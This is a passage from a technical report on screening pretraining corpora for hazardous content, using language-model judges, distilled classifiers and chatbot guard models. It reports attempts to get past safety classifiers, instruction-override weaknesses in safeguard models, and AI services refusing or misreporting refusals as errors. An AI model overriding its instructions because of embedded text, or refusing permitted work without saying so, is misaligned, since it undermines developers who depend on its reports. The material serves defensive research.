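Most of the loss is in recall. The R1-distilled model found at most about five of the toxic pages, of which there were no more than 167. The team attributes this to having tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. That is probably part of the reason, but GPT-4o had also selected most of the test pages, which gives it an advantage. Some of the other models may simply be weaker judges. The 3% recall might even come from replies in the wrong format, if the scoring counted those as "safe". Separating these causes would require tuning a prompt for each model and comparing the results.

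### Moving a prompt to another model

The models in that table date from early 2025 or before. More recent comparisons show smaller losses, but moving a prompt is still a gamble. Park and colleagues gave their finished prompt to four models:

| Model | Sensitive texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
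| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, which made the model in the first row. Ministral and Llama are about the same size, yet Llama missed over three times as many sensitive texts. Claude Haiku caught slightly fewer than Ministral but raised far fewer false alarms. The filter's caution therefore varied by model, even with the same written rules.

Studies of automatically tuned prompts have tested them on other tasks. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. When used on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the tuned prompts usually still beat the untuned ones, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when one model used a prompt tuned for another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization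 of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), using a prompt tuned for another model helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16.

A collapse like TTP's therefore looks unusual, but a developer can't tell in advance which transfers will go badly. Developers have to retest the judge on labelled documents whenever the model changes, including when the supplier replaces an old version with a new one. Individual labels can also change while average accuracy stays the same. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of models it compared disagreed on the safety labels for 10–20% of chatbot conversations, even when both models came from the same family.

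### Models trained to apply any policy

Some newer language models have extra training in applying whatever written policy a developer supplies. OpenAI released two of them in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with weights that anyone can download. Each model reads the policy and the text, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Both follow the method of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

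OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well they did:

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
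| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The scores in the first column look low because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. With five policies and independent mistakes, for example, 46% overall would mean about 86% on each policy. The extra training added 11 to 14 percentage points on this test but only about 2 to 4 on the two public ones. The larger safeguard model was barely better than the smaller one, which costs less to run. ToxicChat consists of messages to a chatbot, and none of the three tests measures performance on long scientific documents.

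The extra training also seems to have made it easier for a message to override the models' standing instructions. In OpenAI's tests of this, the smaller safeguard model followed its instructions in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. These were chat tests, but web pages can also contain text addressed to AI models, so telling a model to ignore commands in a document is not a reliable defense.

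Other developers have adopted this approach. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a small Gemma model to check a text against each of several numbered policies separately. Most of the model's improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that improved most.

### Different verdicts on the same document

A judge can label the same document differently on two runs. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, which should make its verdicts repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity*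 (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Ayyagari ran newer judges ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost 10%. The likely cause is tiny differences in arithmetic, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. All of these judges compared or scored chatbot answers. Verdicts on clearly harmless web pages would probably change less often.

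When a filter's judge is run again, the verdicts that change are mostly those on borderline documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict varied at all. The filter may therefore remove about the same number of documents in each run, but not the same ones. An auditor who needs to know why a particular document was kept should have the stored verdict, since running the judge again may give a different one. Taking a vote over several runs makes verdicts steadier but costs several times as much.

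### Refusals

Companies that offer models over the internet often screen incoming text for dangerous material, which can block the documents a hazard judge has to read. When Idahl and colleagues were labelling training data for propella-1, the suppliers' content filters sometimes refused problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand.

Refusals can appear as technical errors or be attributed to length. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat texts on social issues. DeepSeek's service often returned an invalid-request error for correctly formed requests. GPT-4.1 refused 166 times in the first round, citing length in 103 of those cases.

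A pipeline that treats failed requests as "not hazardous" will tend to keep the documents it was built to find. Treating every failure as "hazardous" is safer but would also remove harmless documents that were too long for the model. Developers can instead log failures separately and send them to another model or a person. Running an open-weight model on their own computers, as O'Brien and colleagues could with Llama, avoids the supplier's filter, though the model itself may still refuse.

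### The case against judges

The most obvious objection to using a judge is its cost. Li, Zeller and colleagues estimated that running theirs over one web corpus would cost about $46 million. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than its judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Even a judge that does well in tests may not improve a filter, as Chen and colleagues found when adding one made theirs worse.

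A judge's stated reasons are useful for finding errors, but they do not prove that it followed the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its safeguard models can include rules that are not in any policy the developer supplied. A reviewer should check the reasons against both the policy and the document.

Vague definitions are harder to fix. *BioTIER* describes the boundary between acceptable and high-risk biology as a gradient, but a judge gives every document a definite label, so small choices of wording determine where the line falls. The prompt in O'Brien and colleagues' study first asks whether a document "contains" any of the listed knowledge, and later whether it is "related to" the listed categories. An article about how the pandemic affected shops is related to a virus but contains no technical knowledge about it. Non-technical articles of this kind were a common false alarm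 in the samples of filtered-out documents that the researchers checked. The prompt's wording allows such mistakes, though the classifier trained partly on the judge's labels may have made them on its own.

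## Training small classifiers on a large model's judgments

When a judge is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, a developer can run it on a sample, then train a small classifier to give the same labels. Li, Zeller and colleagues did this with their school-level judge. Researchers call the method distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small classifier as the student. Idahl and colleagues describe it as the dominant way to filter web text for quality since 2024, and several teams have used it to find harmful text.

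### The recipe

1. Draw a sample of documents from the corpus. If the hazard is rare, draw some of them from documents that a cheap filter has flagged, or the sample will contain almost no hazardous examples.
2. Have the teacher label each document, with either a yes or no or a graded score.
3. Set aside some documents for choosing the threshold and others for the final test.
4. Rebalance the rest, usually by dropping most of the harmless documents.
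5. Train the student to predict the teacher's labels.
6. Run the student on the documents set aside for this purpose and choose a threshold that gives the desired recall or false-positive rate.
7. Score the whole corpus, and remove or escalate every document above the threshold.

As with the Deep Ignorance training set, the rebalancing in step 4 raises the student's scores. If the developer keeps a random fraction *k* of the harmless documents, and the scores are otherwise accurate probabilities, the correction is

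odds in the corpus = *k* × odds from the student's score,

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the developer kept one harmless document in 30, a score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 30, or about a 3% chance that the teacher would call the document hazardous. It is simpler to leave the documents for step 6 in their natural proportions and read the threshold off them directly.

The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Li, Zeller and colleagues wanted almost no advanced text in their elementary-school corpus. In their tests, the finished pipeline let almost none through but discarded about 60% of the suitable documents.

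### The training loss

A student that answers yes or no computes a number *z* for each document and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the binary cross-entropy, averaged over *N* documents:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

Here *y* is the teacher's label, 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. When the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so the formula penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher heavily. It does not depend on whether the document really is hazardous.

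If the teacher gives graded scores, say from 0 to 5, the student can output *z* itself and minimise the mean squared error, (1/*N*) Σ (*s* − *z*)², where *s* is the teacher's score. If the teacher's score is 4, predicting 3 gives a squared error of 1, and predicting 0 gives 16. Treating the six scores as unrelated classes would make both mistakes equally bad.

*Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared training a student with squared error and with separate classes, using French medical web pages that a teacher model had scored for educational value. Squared error gave an F1 score of 0.60, and separate classes gave 0.56. The choice of how to round the student's decimal scores to whole numbers made a bigger difference. What the paper calls "round-up", presumably ordinary rounding to the nearest whole number, gave 0.66 for the final version of the student, while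 always rounding down gave 0.47.

Squared error has a drawback for hazard filters, where accuracy matters most at the top of the scale. When a document's score is uncertain, predicting the average of the likely scores minimizes the expected error, so uncertain documents get middling scores. This may be why the medical classifier found only 57% of the pages that the teacher had scored 5, although 75% of the 5s it gave were correct. A developer who wants to catch most of the worst documents may have to set the threshold well below the top score.

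### From educational pages to harmful ones

FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, popularized this method. Its developers had Llama 3 score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a simple classifier on top of an existing encoder to predict those scores, and kept the pages that scored high enough. According to Idahl and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu matched the next-best open dataset on the MMLU exam with about an eighth of the training tokens. They add that the quality filter also selected for topic, favouring history and science and removing pages on entertainment, business and travel.

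Other teams have used this method for Portuguese and Hindi. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that the original classifier, trained only on English, did not work well on Portuguese. The team translated the teacher model's prompt, had GPT-4o label 120,000 Portuguese documents and trained a new classifier on the labels. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi model for which Qwen2.5-32B scored 320,000 documents for toxicity as well as educational value. The team then trained small classifiers on the scores.

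*Apertus* (2025) describes toxicity filters trained on existing annotated datasets instead of on a teacher model's labels. The team set the threshold by quota, removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. A quota makes the loss of data predictable, but it removes 5% whether the true share of toxic text is 1% or 10%.

### HarmFormer

HarmFormer, from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, is one of the best-documented small classifiers trained on a large model's judgments of harmful web pages. GPT-4o used the TTP prompt to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. It judged 2.1% to 4.1% of each collection toxic. The team then dropped most of the safe pages and kept 258,000 pages, using 90% for training and 5% each for development and testing. The reported sizes of the three parts (253,000, 14,000 and 14,000)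 add up to 281,000, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

The student is a Longformer, an encoder designed for longer texts, with 149 million parameters. It reads up to 1,024 tokens and has five output layers, or heads, one for each type of harm. Each head labels the page safe, topical or toxic, so one page can be topical for violence and toxic for misinformation. Training consisted of three passes through the data.

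The team tried several encoders on the same test set, which GPT-4o had also labelled:

| Student | Tokens read | F1 score for toxic pages |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, without further training | 512 | 0.39 |
| HateBERT, trained on the new labels | 512 | 0.81 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the new labels | 512 | 0.82 |
| Longformer, trained on the new labels | 512 | 0.83 |
| Longformer, trained on the new labels | 1,024 | 0.85 |

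For this task, suitable labels mattered far more than the choice of encoder. HateBERT had already been adapted to hate speech, which is only part of what the team was looking for. Training it on the new labels raised its score by 42 points, while the best and worst trained students differ by only four points.

### The ModernBERT filter in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues asked an easier question, whether a document contains proxy knowledge about biological threats. They added one yes-or-no head to ModernBERT-Large and fully fine-tuned the model, adjusting every parameter of the encoder as well as the new head. They trained once on the 198,184 documents in batches of 64, which took about 3,100 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 0.0001 and fell steadily. They tried few other settings, to avoid tuning the classifier too closely to their own data.

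They suggest that ModernBERT beat BERT and SciBERT, BERT's scientific variant, because of its longer window, which is plausible for scientific papers. But ModernBERT-Large is also newer and larger, and doubling HarmFormer's window raised its score by only two points.

The researchers estimated that labeling about 75,000 web documents with Llama 3.3 70B took seven times as much computation as training the student model, ModernBERT, on the full set.

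They also released models trained on data filtered at a different threshold. With the blocklist as a first stage, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the annealing documents, and the 0.0105 they settled on removed 4.96%. On the pretraining corpus, 0.5 removed 0.94%. A classifier that reproduced Llama's labels exactly would remove about the same share, since those labels imply that roughly 1% of the corpus is hazardous by Llama's standard. The lower threshold also removes many documents that only resemble the ones Llama flagged.

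### Choosing a student

The main types of student differ in how much of the model training adjusts and in what comes out:

| Student | What training adjusts | Output | Reading limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Word vectors and output layer | A score per label | None |
| Encoder with frozen parameters, as in *Apertus* | Only a small network on top | A score per label | 512 tokens for many encoders |
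| Fine-tuned encoder, as in HarmFormer | The whole model | A score per label | 1,024 tokens for HarmFormer, 8,192 for ModernBERT |
| Small generative model, as in propella-1 | The whole model | Labels written as text | 64,000 tokens for propella-1 |

A small classifier can learn only the distinctions it can represent. FastText averages its word vectors over a document, so it will struggle to separate a page that endorses a hateful statement from one that quotes it, however accurate the large model's labels are. FastText was considerably less accurate than a stronger classifier when Reflection AI compared them on ordinary web pages. It is a better choice when particular words identify the topic, or when another filter will check the documents it flags.

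Freezing the encoder saves computation. The developer can run it once over the corpus, store the results and train as many small classifiers on them as needed. But if the encoder did not learn to preserve a distinction during its original training, a small classifier cannot recover it. FineWeb-Edu's makers froze their encoder, while Huang and colleagues trained all of theirs.

The propella-1 models of Idahl and colleagues are small language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each reads a document and writes all 18 of its labels as JSON. The team says it chose small language models over encoders because they can read long documents whole, one model can replace separate classifiers for each property, and training builds the labelling rules into the model. With the rules built in, the prompt is 800 tokens long, compared with about 14,000 for the teacher models.

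On 3,000 documents labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, the largest student reached an agreement score of 0.779 and the smallest 0.729, where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest student scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash, a far bigger model that was given the full rules. On the same chip at the same numerical precision, the 4-billion-parameter student processed 22 documents a second. The 0.6-billion-parameter student processed 40, less than twice as many, although it is less than a sixth of the size.

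Generative students suit developers who want to sort a corpus in many ways at once, but they are less useful for finding a single hazard. Propella-1's safety label covers inappropriate or harmful content in general, so it cannot pick out text about weapons. Its five levels also give the developer only four possible cut-offs, unless they extract the model's probability for each level. Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested whether filtering by their labels produces better language models.

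### Finding rare specialist text

Weapons-related text is rare and technical. The closest public evidence on finding it comes from teams collecting specialist documents rather than removing them. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for pages about cybersecurity. The labels for their 4.62 million training texts came from forum categories, tags and keywords, not from a teacher model. Their ModernBERT classifier reached 93.8% precision and 90.2% recall on about 2,460 web articles. It then flagged about 125 million of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents, or 0.51%.

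Given those test scores and the reported accuracy of 97.3%, the classifier must have flagged about 1.2% of the unrelated articles in the test. At that rate, it would have flagged more than twice as many web pages as it did, even if none were about cybersecurity. The unrelated articles in the test must be harder to classify than most of the web, so the 93.8% precision measured in the test is not a reliable estimate of precision on FineWeb.

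Free labels of this kind are useful for identifying broad topics. A forum may have a section for computer security but is unlikely to tag posts by how much they would help an attacker. A developer could use a classifier trained on these labels to find candidate documents and then have a teacher model judge them.

Huang and colleagues trained a student model to sort medical pages into 15 classes, some of them rare. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by Qwen3-30B, then on another 490,000 labelled by the much larger Qwen3-235B. The second stage raised the average F1 score from 0.69 to 0.75. A student trained only on the larger model's labels reached 0.74, so the smaller model's labels added little.

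With only 90,000 labels in the second stage, the average was also 0.74. The extra 400,000 labels therefore made almost no difference to the average, but they brought larger gains in under-represented classes such as clinical guidelines and drug research. Despite these gains and the good average, the final student found only 54% of the clinical guidelines, compared with 86% of the pages on public health, which were five times as common. It found none of the 22 pages in the rarest class, a catch-all for other health content that was probably also hard to define.

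### What students inherit

A test on the teacher's own labels measures imitation, so a student that corrected the teacher's mistakes would lose points.

Suppose that 1% of documents are hazardous and that the teacher mislabels a random 1% of all documents. Half of the documents it calls hazardous are then harmless. Even so, with enough examples a student could learn to separate the two groups perfectly, because nothing in the text predicts which labels are wrong. If *h* is the true probability that a document is hazardous and *e* is the teacher's error rate, the score with the lowest expected cross-entropy is

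*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*h*.

This is 0.99 for a hazardous document and 0.01 for a harmless one, so with a threshold of 0.5 the student classifies every document correctly. But measured against the teacher's labels, its recall is only 50% and its F1 score is about 0.66.

The student can, however, learn a regular pattern in the teacher's errors, such as the false alarms on news reports that HarmFormer shared with its teacher, and copying it raises the F1 score. Systematic errors therefore pass from teacher to student, while random ones only partly average out because real training sets are limited. In the experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, randomly flipped labels did considerable damage.

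HarmFormer shows how far imitation and accuracy can diverge. Two sets of F1 scores from *Towards Safer Pretraining* help to separate them, though they come from different pages:

| Toxic content | Teacher against experts | Student against teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.76 |
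| Self-harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any of these | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On self-harm, the student reproduced the teacher's labels well, but those labels often differed from the experts'. HarmFormer's score of 0.88 therefore probably overstates its accuracy on self-harm, although the experts' test had very few toxic pages on that topic. On hate and violence, the teacher's labels were unreliable and the student reproduced them poorly.

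On OpenAI's public moderation set, whose labels do not come from the teacher, the student's F1 score was 0.73 and the teacher's was 0.80. Some of the drop from 0.85 may be because the texts are much shorter than web pages.

Another student model did worse in an outside check. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a small encoder on the scores. For their own filtering, they also prompted Qwen 2.5 7B with the same instructions and used whichever score was higher. This improves recall, but a false alarm from either model is enough to flag a page. They tested their classifiers against GPT-4o-mini scores held out from training.

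Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later ran the released encoder on Dolma 3, a different pretraining corpus. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that the encoder had scored 5, the label for severe harm. Claude also gave a 5 to 2.7% of them, and gave a 0 or 1 to 61%. Typical false alarms included records of who owns a web address, spam, source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals. Claude gave a lower score to 98% of the documents that the encoder had scored 4.

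Claude may use the scale more strictly than GPT-4o-mini, which could explain many of the smaller differences but hardly explains top scores on web-address records. Much of the low precision probably comes from the base rate. The encoder gave a 5 to about 1% of all documents, so a false-positive rate of only 1% would be enough to make precision this low. The audit does not show which mistakes the student learned from the teacher and which it introduced itself. It also covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it could not measure how many harmful documents the encoder missed.

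Minder and colleagues could tolerate the false alarms because they used the encoder mainly to choose which documents to add commentary to. A filter that made the same errors and deleted what it flagged would remove mostly harmless text.

### Correcting the labels

Developers can reduce random errors by having the teacher check its work. Huang and colleagues found that a single pass of labelling was unreliable for another of their students, which marks medical terms, so they had the teacher review and correct its first answers. Idahl and colleagues drew their training labels from several large models. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but they warn that their students and the model used to test them may still share errors. High agreement between them would then hide those errors.

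Human labels are more independent than the large model's, and active learning helps make good use of a limited number of them. The developer trains a first student, uses its scores to pick the documents whose labels would be most informative, has people label those, and trains again. Developers often pick borderline documents, with scores near 0.5.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used this kind of selection on chatbot prompts. They trained three ModernBERT-Large classifiers on part of an existing dataset and picked other prompts whose predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. People then labelled 1,275 of these prompts, and their labels matched the original labels only 72% of the time.

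Not all of the remaining 28% were mistakes in the old dataset. The annotators also disagreed with one another fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, so some of these prompts may have no clear answer. Language models trained on this small set did well on five publicly available safety tests. But the experiment compared training methods, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing borderline prompts instead of random ones.

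Borderline selection also overlooks errors with very high or very low scores. A student that has learned to treat news reports as toxic will give them high scores, well outside the range that people review, and a hazardous document that the teacher consistently misses will get a score near 0. To find these errors, people have to label documents from across the whole range of scores. False alarms are fairly easy to find, since a few hundred flagged documents are enough to reveal a pattern like the one in Minder and colleagues' audit, and the developer can add correctly labelled examples to the training set. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among millions of low-scoring documents, so a reviewer has to search likely places, such as specialist forums or papers on the hazard in question.

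## Reusing safety classifiers built for chatbots

Training a student classifier takes a carefully written prompt, a teacher model and thousands of labelled documents. A developer could skip this by running an existing classifier over the corpus. The obvious candidates are conversational safety classifiers, or guard models, which check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Many are free to download, and they come with a list of harms to check for.

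### What guard models learn from

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is one of the best-known safety classifiers. *RSafe* (2025) describes it as a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on synthetic and human-labelled examples to judge both users' messages and chatbots' replies. OpenAI trained its moderation classifier on more than 150,000 labelled texts, some of them from real use of its products. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is an older tool for scoring comments in online discussions.

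Many of the labels make sense only within a conversation. *WildGuard* (2024) presents another guard model, whose developers asked GPT-4 whether the assistant in each exchange should answer the request, whether it answered or refused, and whether any answer it gave was harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a newer model trained on WildGuard's labels. Its developers also had GPT-4.1 sort the unsafe texts into 14 categories of harm.

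Guard models also learn to judge the user's intent. The written rules behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) list legitimate contexts the classifier should allow, including journalism, defensive analysis and high-level education. The classifier's harmless training examples share their topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones but differ in what the user is trying to do.

### Moderation tools in training-data pipelines

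Developers have used moderation tools on training data for years. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) lists several cases. DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography, and Google used a version of Perspective to mark part of the training data for PaLM 2.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI uses its moderation classifiers to monitor how people use its models, and offers some of them to other developers for filtering content in their own products. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company also uses its Moderation API and other safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of training data. Its only example is sexual content, including content that involves minors. A moderation tool suits that job because it has a category for such content and a short passage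 is usually enough to recognise it. The system card does not mention using these tools to filter out weapons knowledge, and it gives no error rates.

Relying on another company's service also carries the risk that the company will shut it down. Jigsaw announces on its *Perspective API* page that it will close the service on December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody who filtered a corpus with Perspective will be able to rerun the filter or check how it scores a disputed document. A guard model with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

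### How documents differ from chats

Guard models classify chat messages, so the developer has to present a web page as either a user's message or an assistant's reply. If the page is presented as a user's message, the model checks for a harmful request, but most pages contain no request. Presenting it as a reply makes more sense because the model then judges the information given, though the request that would normally come before the reply is missing.

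Judging documents by intent is a bigger problem for a weapons filter. A virology paper may explain in neutral language how a mutation helps a virus spread. A guard model that has learned to allow educational and research content would probably let the paper through, because it has a legitimate purpose and promotes nothing harmful, but a filter for hazardous knowledge may need to remove it. The web-page classifiers in *Towards Safer Pretraining* have the same limitation. Their definition of acceptable "topical" pages includes tutorials on ethical hacking, which a filter for cybersecurity knowledge might target.

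Documents are also much longer than most chat messages. A hundred-page thesis can contain a single hazardous paragraph, and training on short exchanges does little to prepare a model to find it.

Classifiers also have lower precision when harmful text is rare. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.8% of them, but human annotators who applied Llama Guard's own categories agreed with only 13.6% of its flags, so 9.3% of all prompts were false alarms. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter version had a precision of 7.8%.

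The researchers attribute the results to poor calibration on Polish text, so the classifiers might do better in English. They could not measure recall because the annotators read only texts that at least one classifier had flagged. Still, the texts were chatbot prompts, which guard models are designed to classify. If Llama Guard raised false alarms at the same rate on a pretraining corpus, it would wrongly flag more documents than O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged in total.

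Few guard models have learned much about technical weapons content. Llama Guard 3 uses a standard list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. The list includes weapons of mass destruction, but that doesn't guarantee that the model was trained on technical examples. When Maini and colleagues wanted to count weapons-related text in their corpus, they searched for phrases such as "biological warfare" and "toxic gas". People use these phrases when they talk about weapons, but a paper on how a protein binds to cells may contain none of them. Training data made of chat requests probably also contains more general talk about weapons than technical material.

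### Tests on short texts and web pages

The team behind *Towards Safer Pretraining* compared existing tools on OpenAI's public moderation set, which has 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless short texts:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3, with its own categories | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the test's category descriptions | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
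| Llama Guard 3, with descriptions and two examples per category | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Giving Llama Guard descriptions of the test's categories helped a little, mostly by reducing false alarms. The team's own tools did better, with TTP scoring 0.80 and HarmFormer 0.73.

That ranking is uncertain. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, also tested Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's set and got an F1 score of 0.79, about as good as TTP and better than HarmFormer. The two teams' results may differ because they used different prompts or combined the categories differently. A purpose-built tool may therefore have little or no advantage on short texts.

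On TTP-Eval's full web pages, Perspective scored 0.63 and TTP scored 0.83. The team fed Perspective each page in short pieces and tuned its threshold. Perspective scored only 0.03 lower than on the short texts, so length does not seem to be its main weakness. It missed nearly half of the toxic material on both tests, which the team attributes to Perspective being trained mainly on hate, sexual content and bias.

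Neither test covers weapons knowledge. The moderation set contains sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. TTP-Eval assesses whether a page promotes harm, not whether it teaches something dangerous.

Maini and colleagues ran the most direct test of a guard model on pretraining documents. They took educational web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 to 5 for harm and checked how many of the harmful ones Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. It flagged 10% of the pages that scored at least 1 and 26% of those that scored at least 3. A profanity checker used in an older corpus flagged 3% and 9%, respectively.

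These figures partly reflect different definitions of harm. On this scale, a page can score 1 for mild swearing or a mention of alcohol, and 3 for stereotypes or a brief mention of weapons. Llama Guard's developers didn't intend it to flag most of this content. The scale measures whether a text is suitable for a general audience. A calmly written paper on dangerous pathogens would probably score low, so even a perfect result on this test would not show that Llama Guard can find weapons knowledge.

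Models with chat safety training can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless pages. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, as a judge, it often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One was an article about motorised sunglasses that joked about the sun "sending radiation right at you". The model gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

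### Specialist language

Choi and colleagues tested whether guard models recognise harm expressed in professional jargon. They collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, then had GPT-4o write harmful prompts using them. One is a question about how to hide high "haircuts" in a valuation. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it could mislead investors. Three language models labelled the texts, and people with banking experience checked the finance portion.

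The team trained its own guard model, ExpGuard, on similar data and compared it with others on 2,275 test items:

| Classifier | F1 score on prompts | F1 score on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, from Google | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard, trained without the specialist data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
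| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

The first two tools caught almost nothing. Their categories cover content such as hate and sexual material, and a polite question about asset values contains neither. Guard models built on large language models scored from 17% to 84% on prompts, even though none had trained on ExpGuard's data. A developer can't assume that a guard model will handle a new field just because it is a capable language model.

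Adding specialist training data raised ExpGuard's score by eight points on prompts but by less than one on replies. Document filters may still need such data, even though documents spell out their information as replies do. The dataset pairs harmful prompts with both compliant answers and refusals, so a classifier can get many replies right just by recognising a refusal, which it can't do with documents.

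ExpGuard's scores are probably somewhat inflated, since its training and test prompts came from the same process. The test has no section on weapons science, but it shows that tools that work well on everyday text can fail on technical language, which a weapons filter will often have to process.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has built guard models specifically to stop users from extracting weapons-related knowledge from its model Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them.

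The developers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that list permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes queries for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. To make the examples more varied, the developers translate and paraphrase them and add versions that imitate known attempts to get past safeguards. They also add ordinary harmless texts collected from contractors to reduce false alarms.

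Finally, they fine-tune one language model to judge users' messages and another to judge replies. The reply classifier makes a new prediction after every token, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. For a reply of *T* tokens with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

*L* = *λL*<sub>NTP</sub> + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), summed over *i* = 1, …, *T*.

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the predicted probability, after the first *i* tokens, that the whole reply is harmful. BCE is the binary cross-entropy used to train yes-or-no student models, applied at each position. *L*<sub>NTP</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which limits overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight. Every position has the label of the full reply, so nobody has to mark the harmful words. A corpus filter doesn't need these early predictions because it has the whole document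 from the start.

People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version of a chatbot system protected by safety classifiers. None found a general method of getting detailed answers to all ten test questions. A later version refused over 95% of automated attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

That increase is small for a chatbot. But in a corpus where 100 documents in a million are hazardous, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38% would have a precision below 3%.

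### From chats to documents at Anthropic

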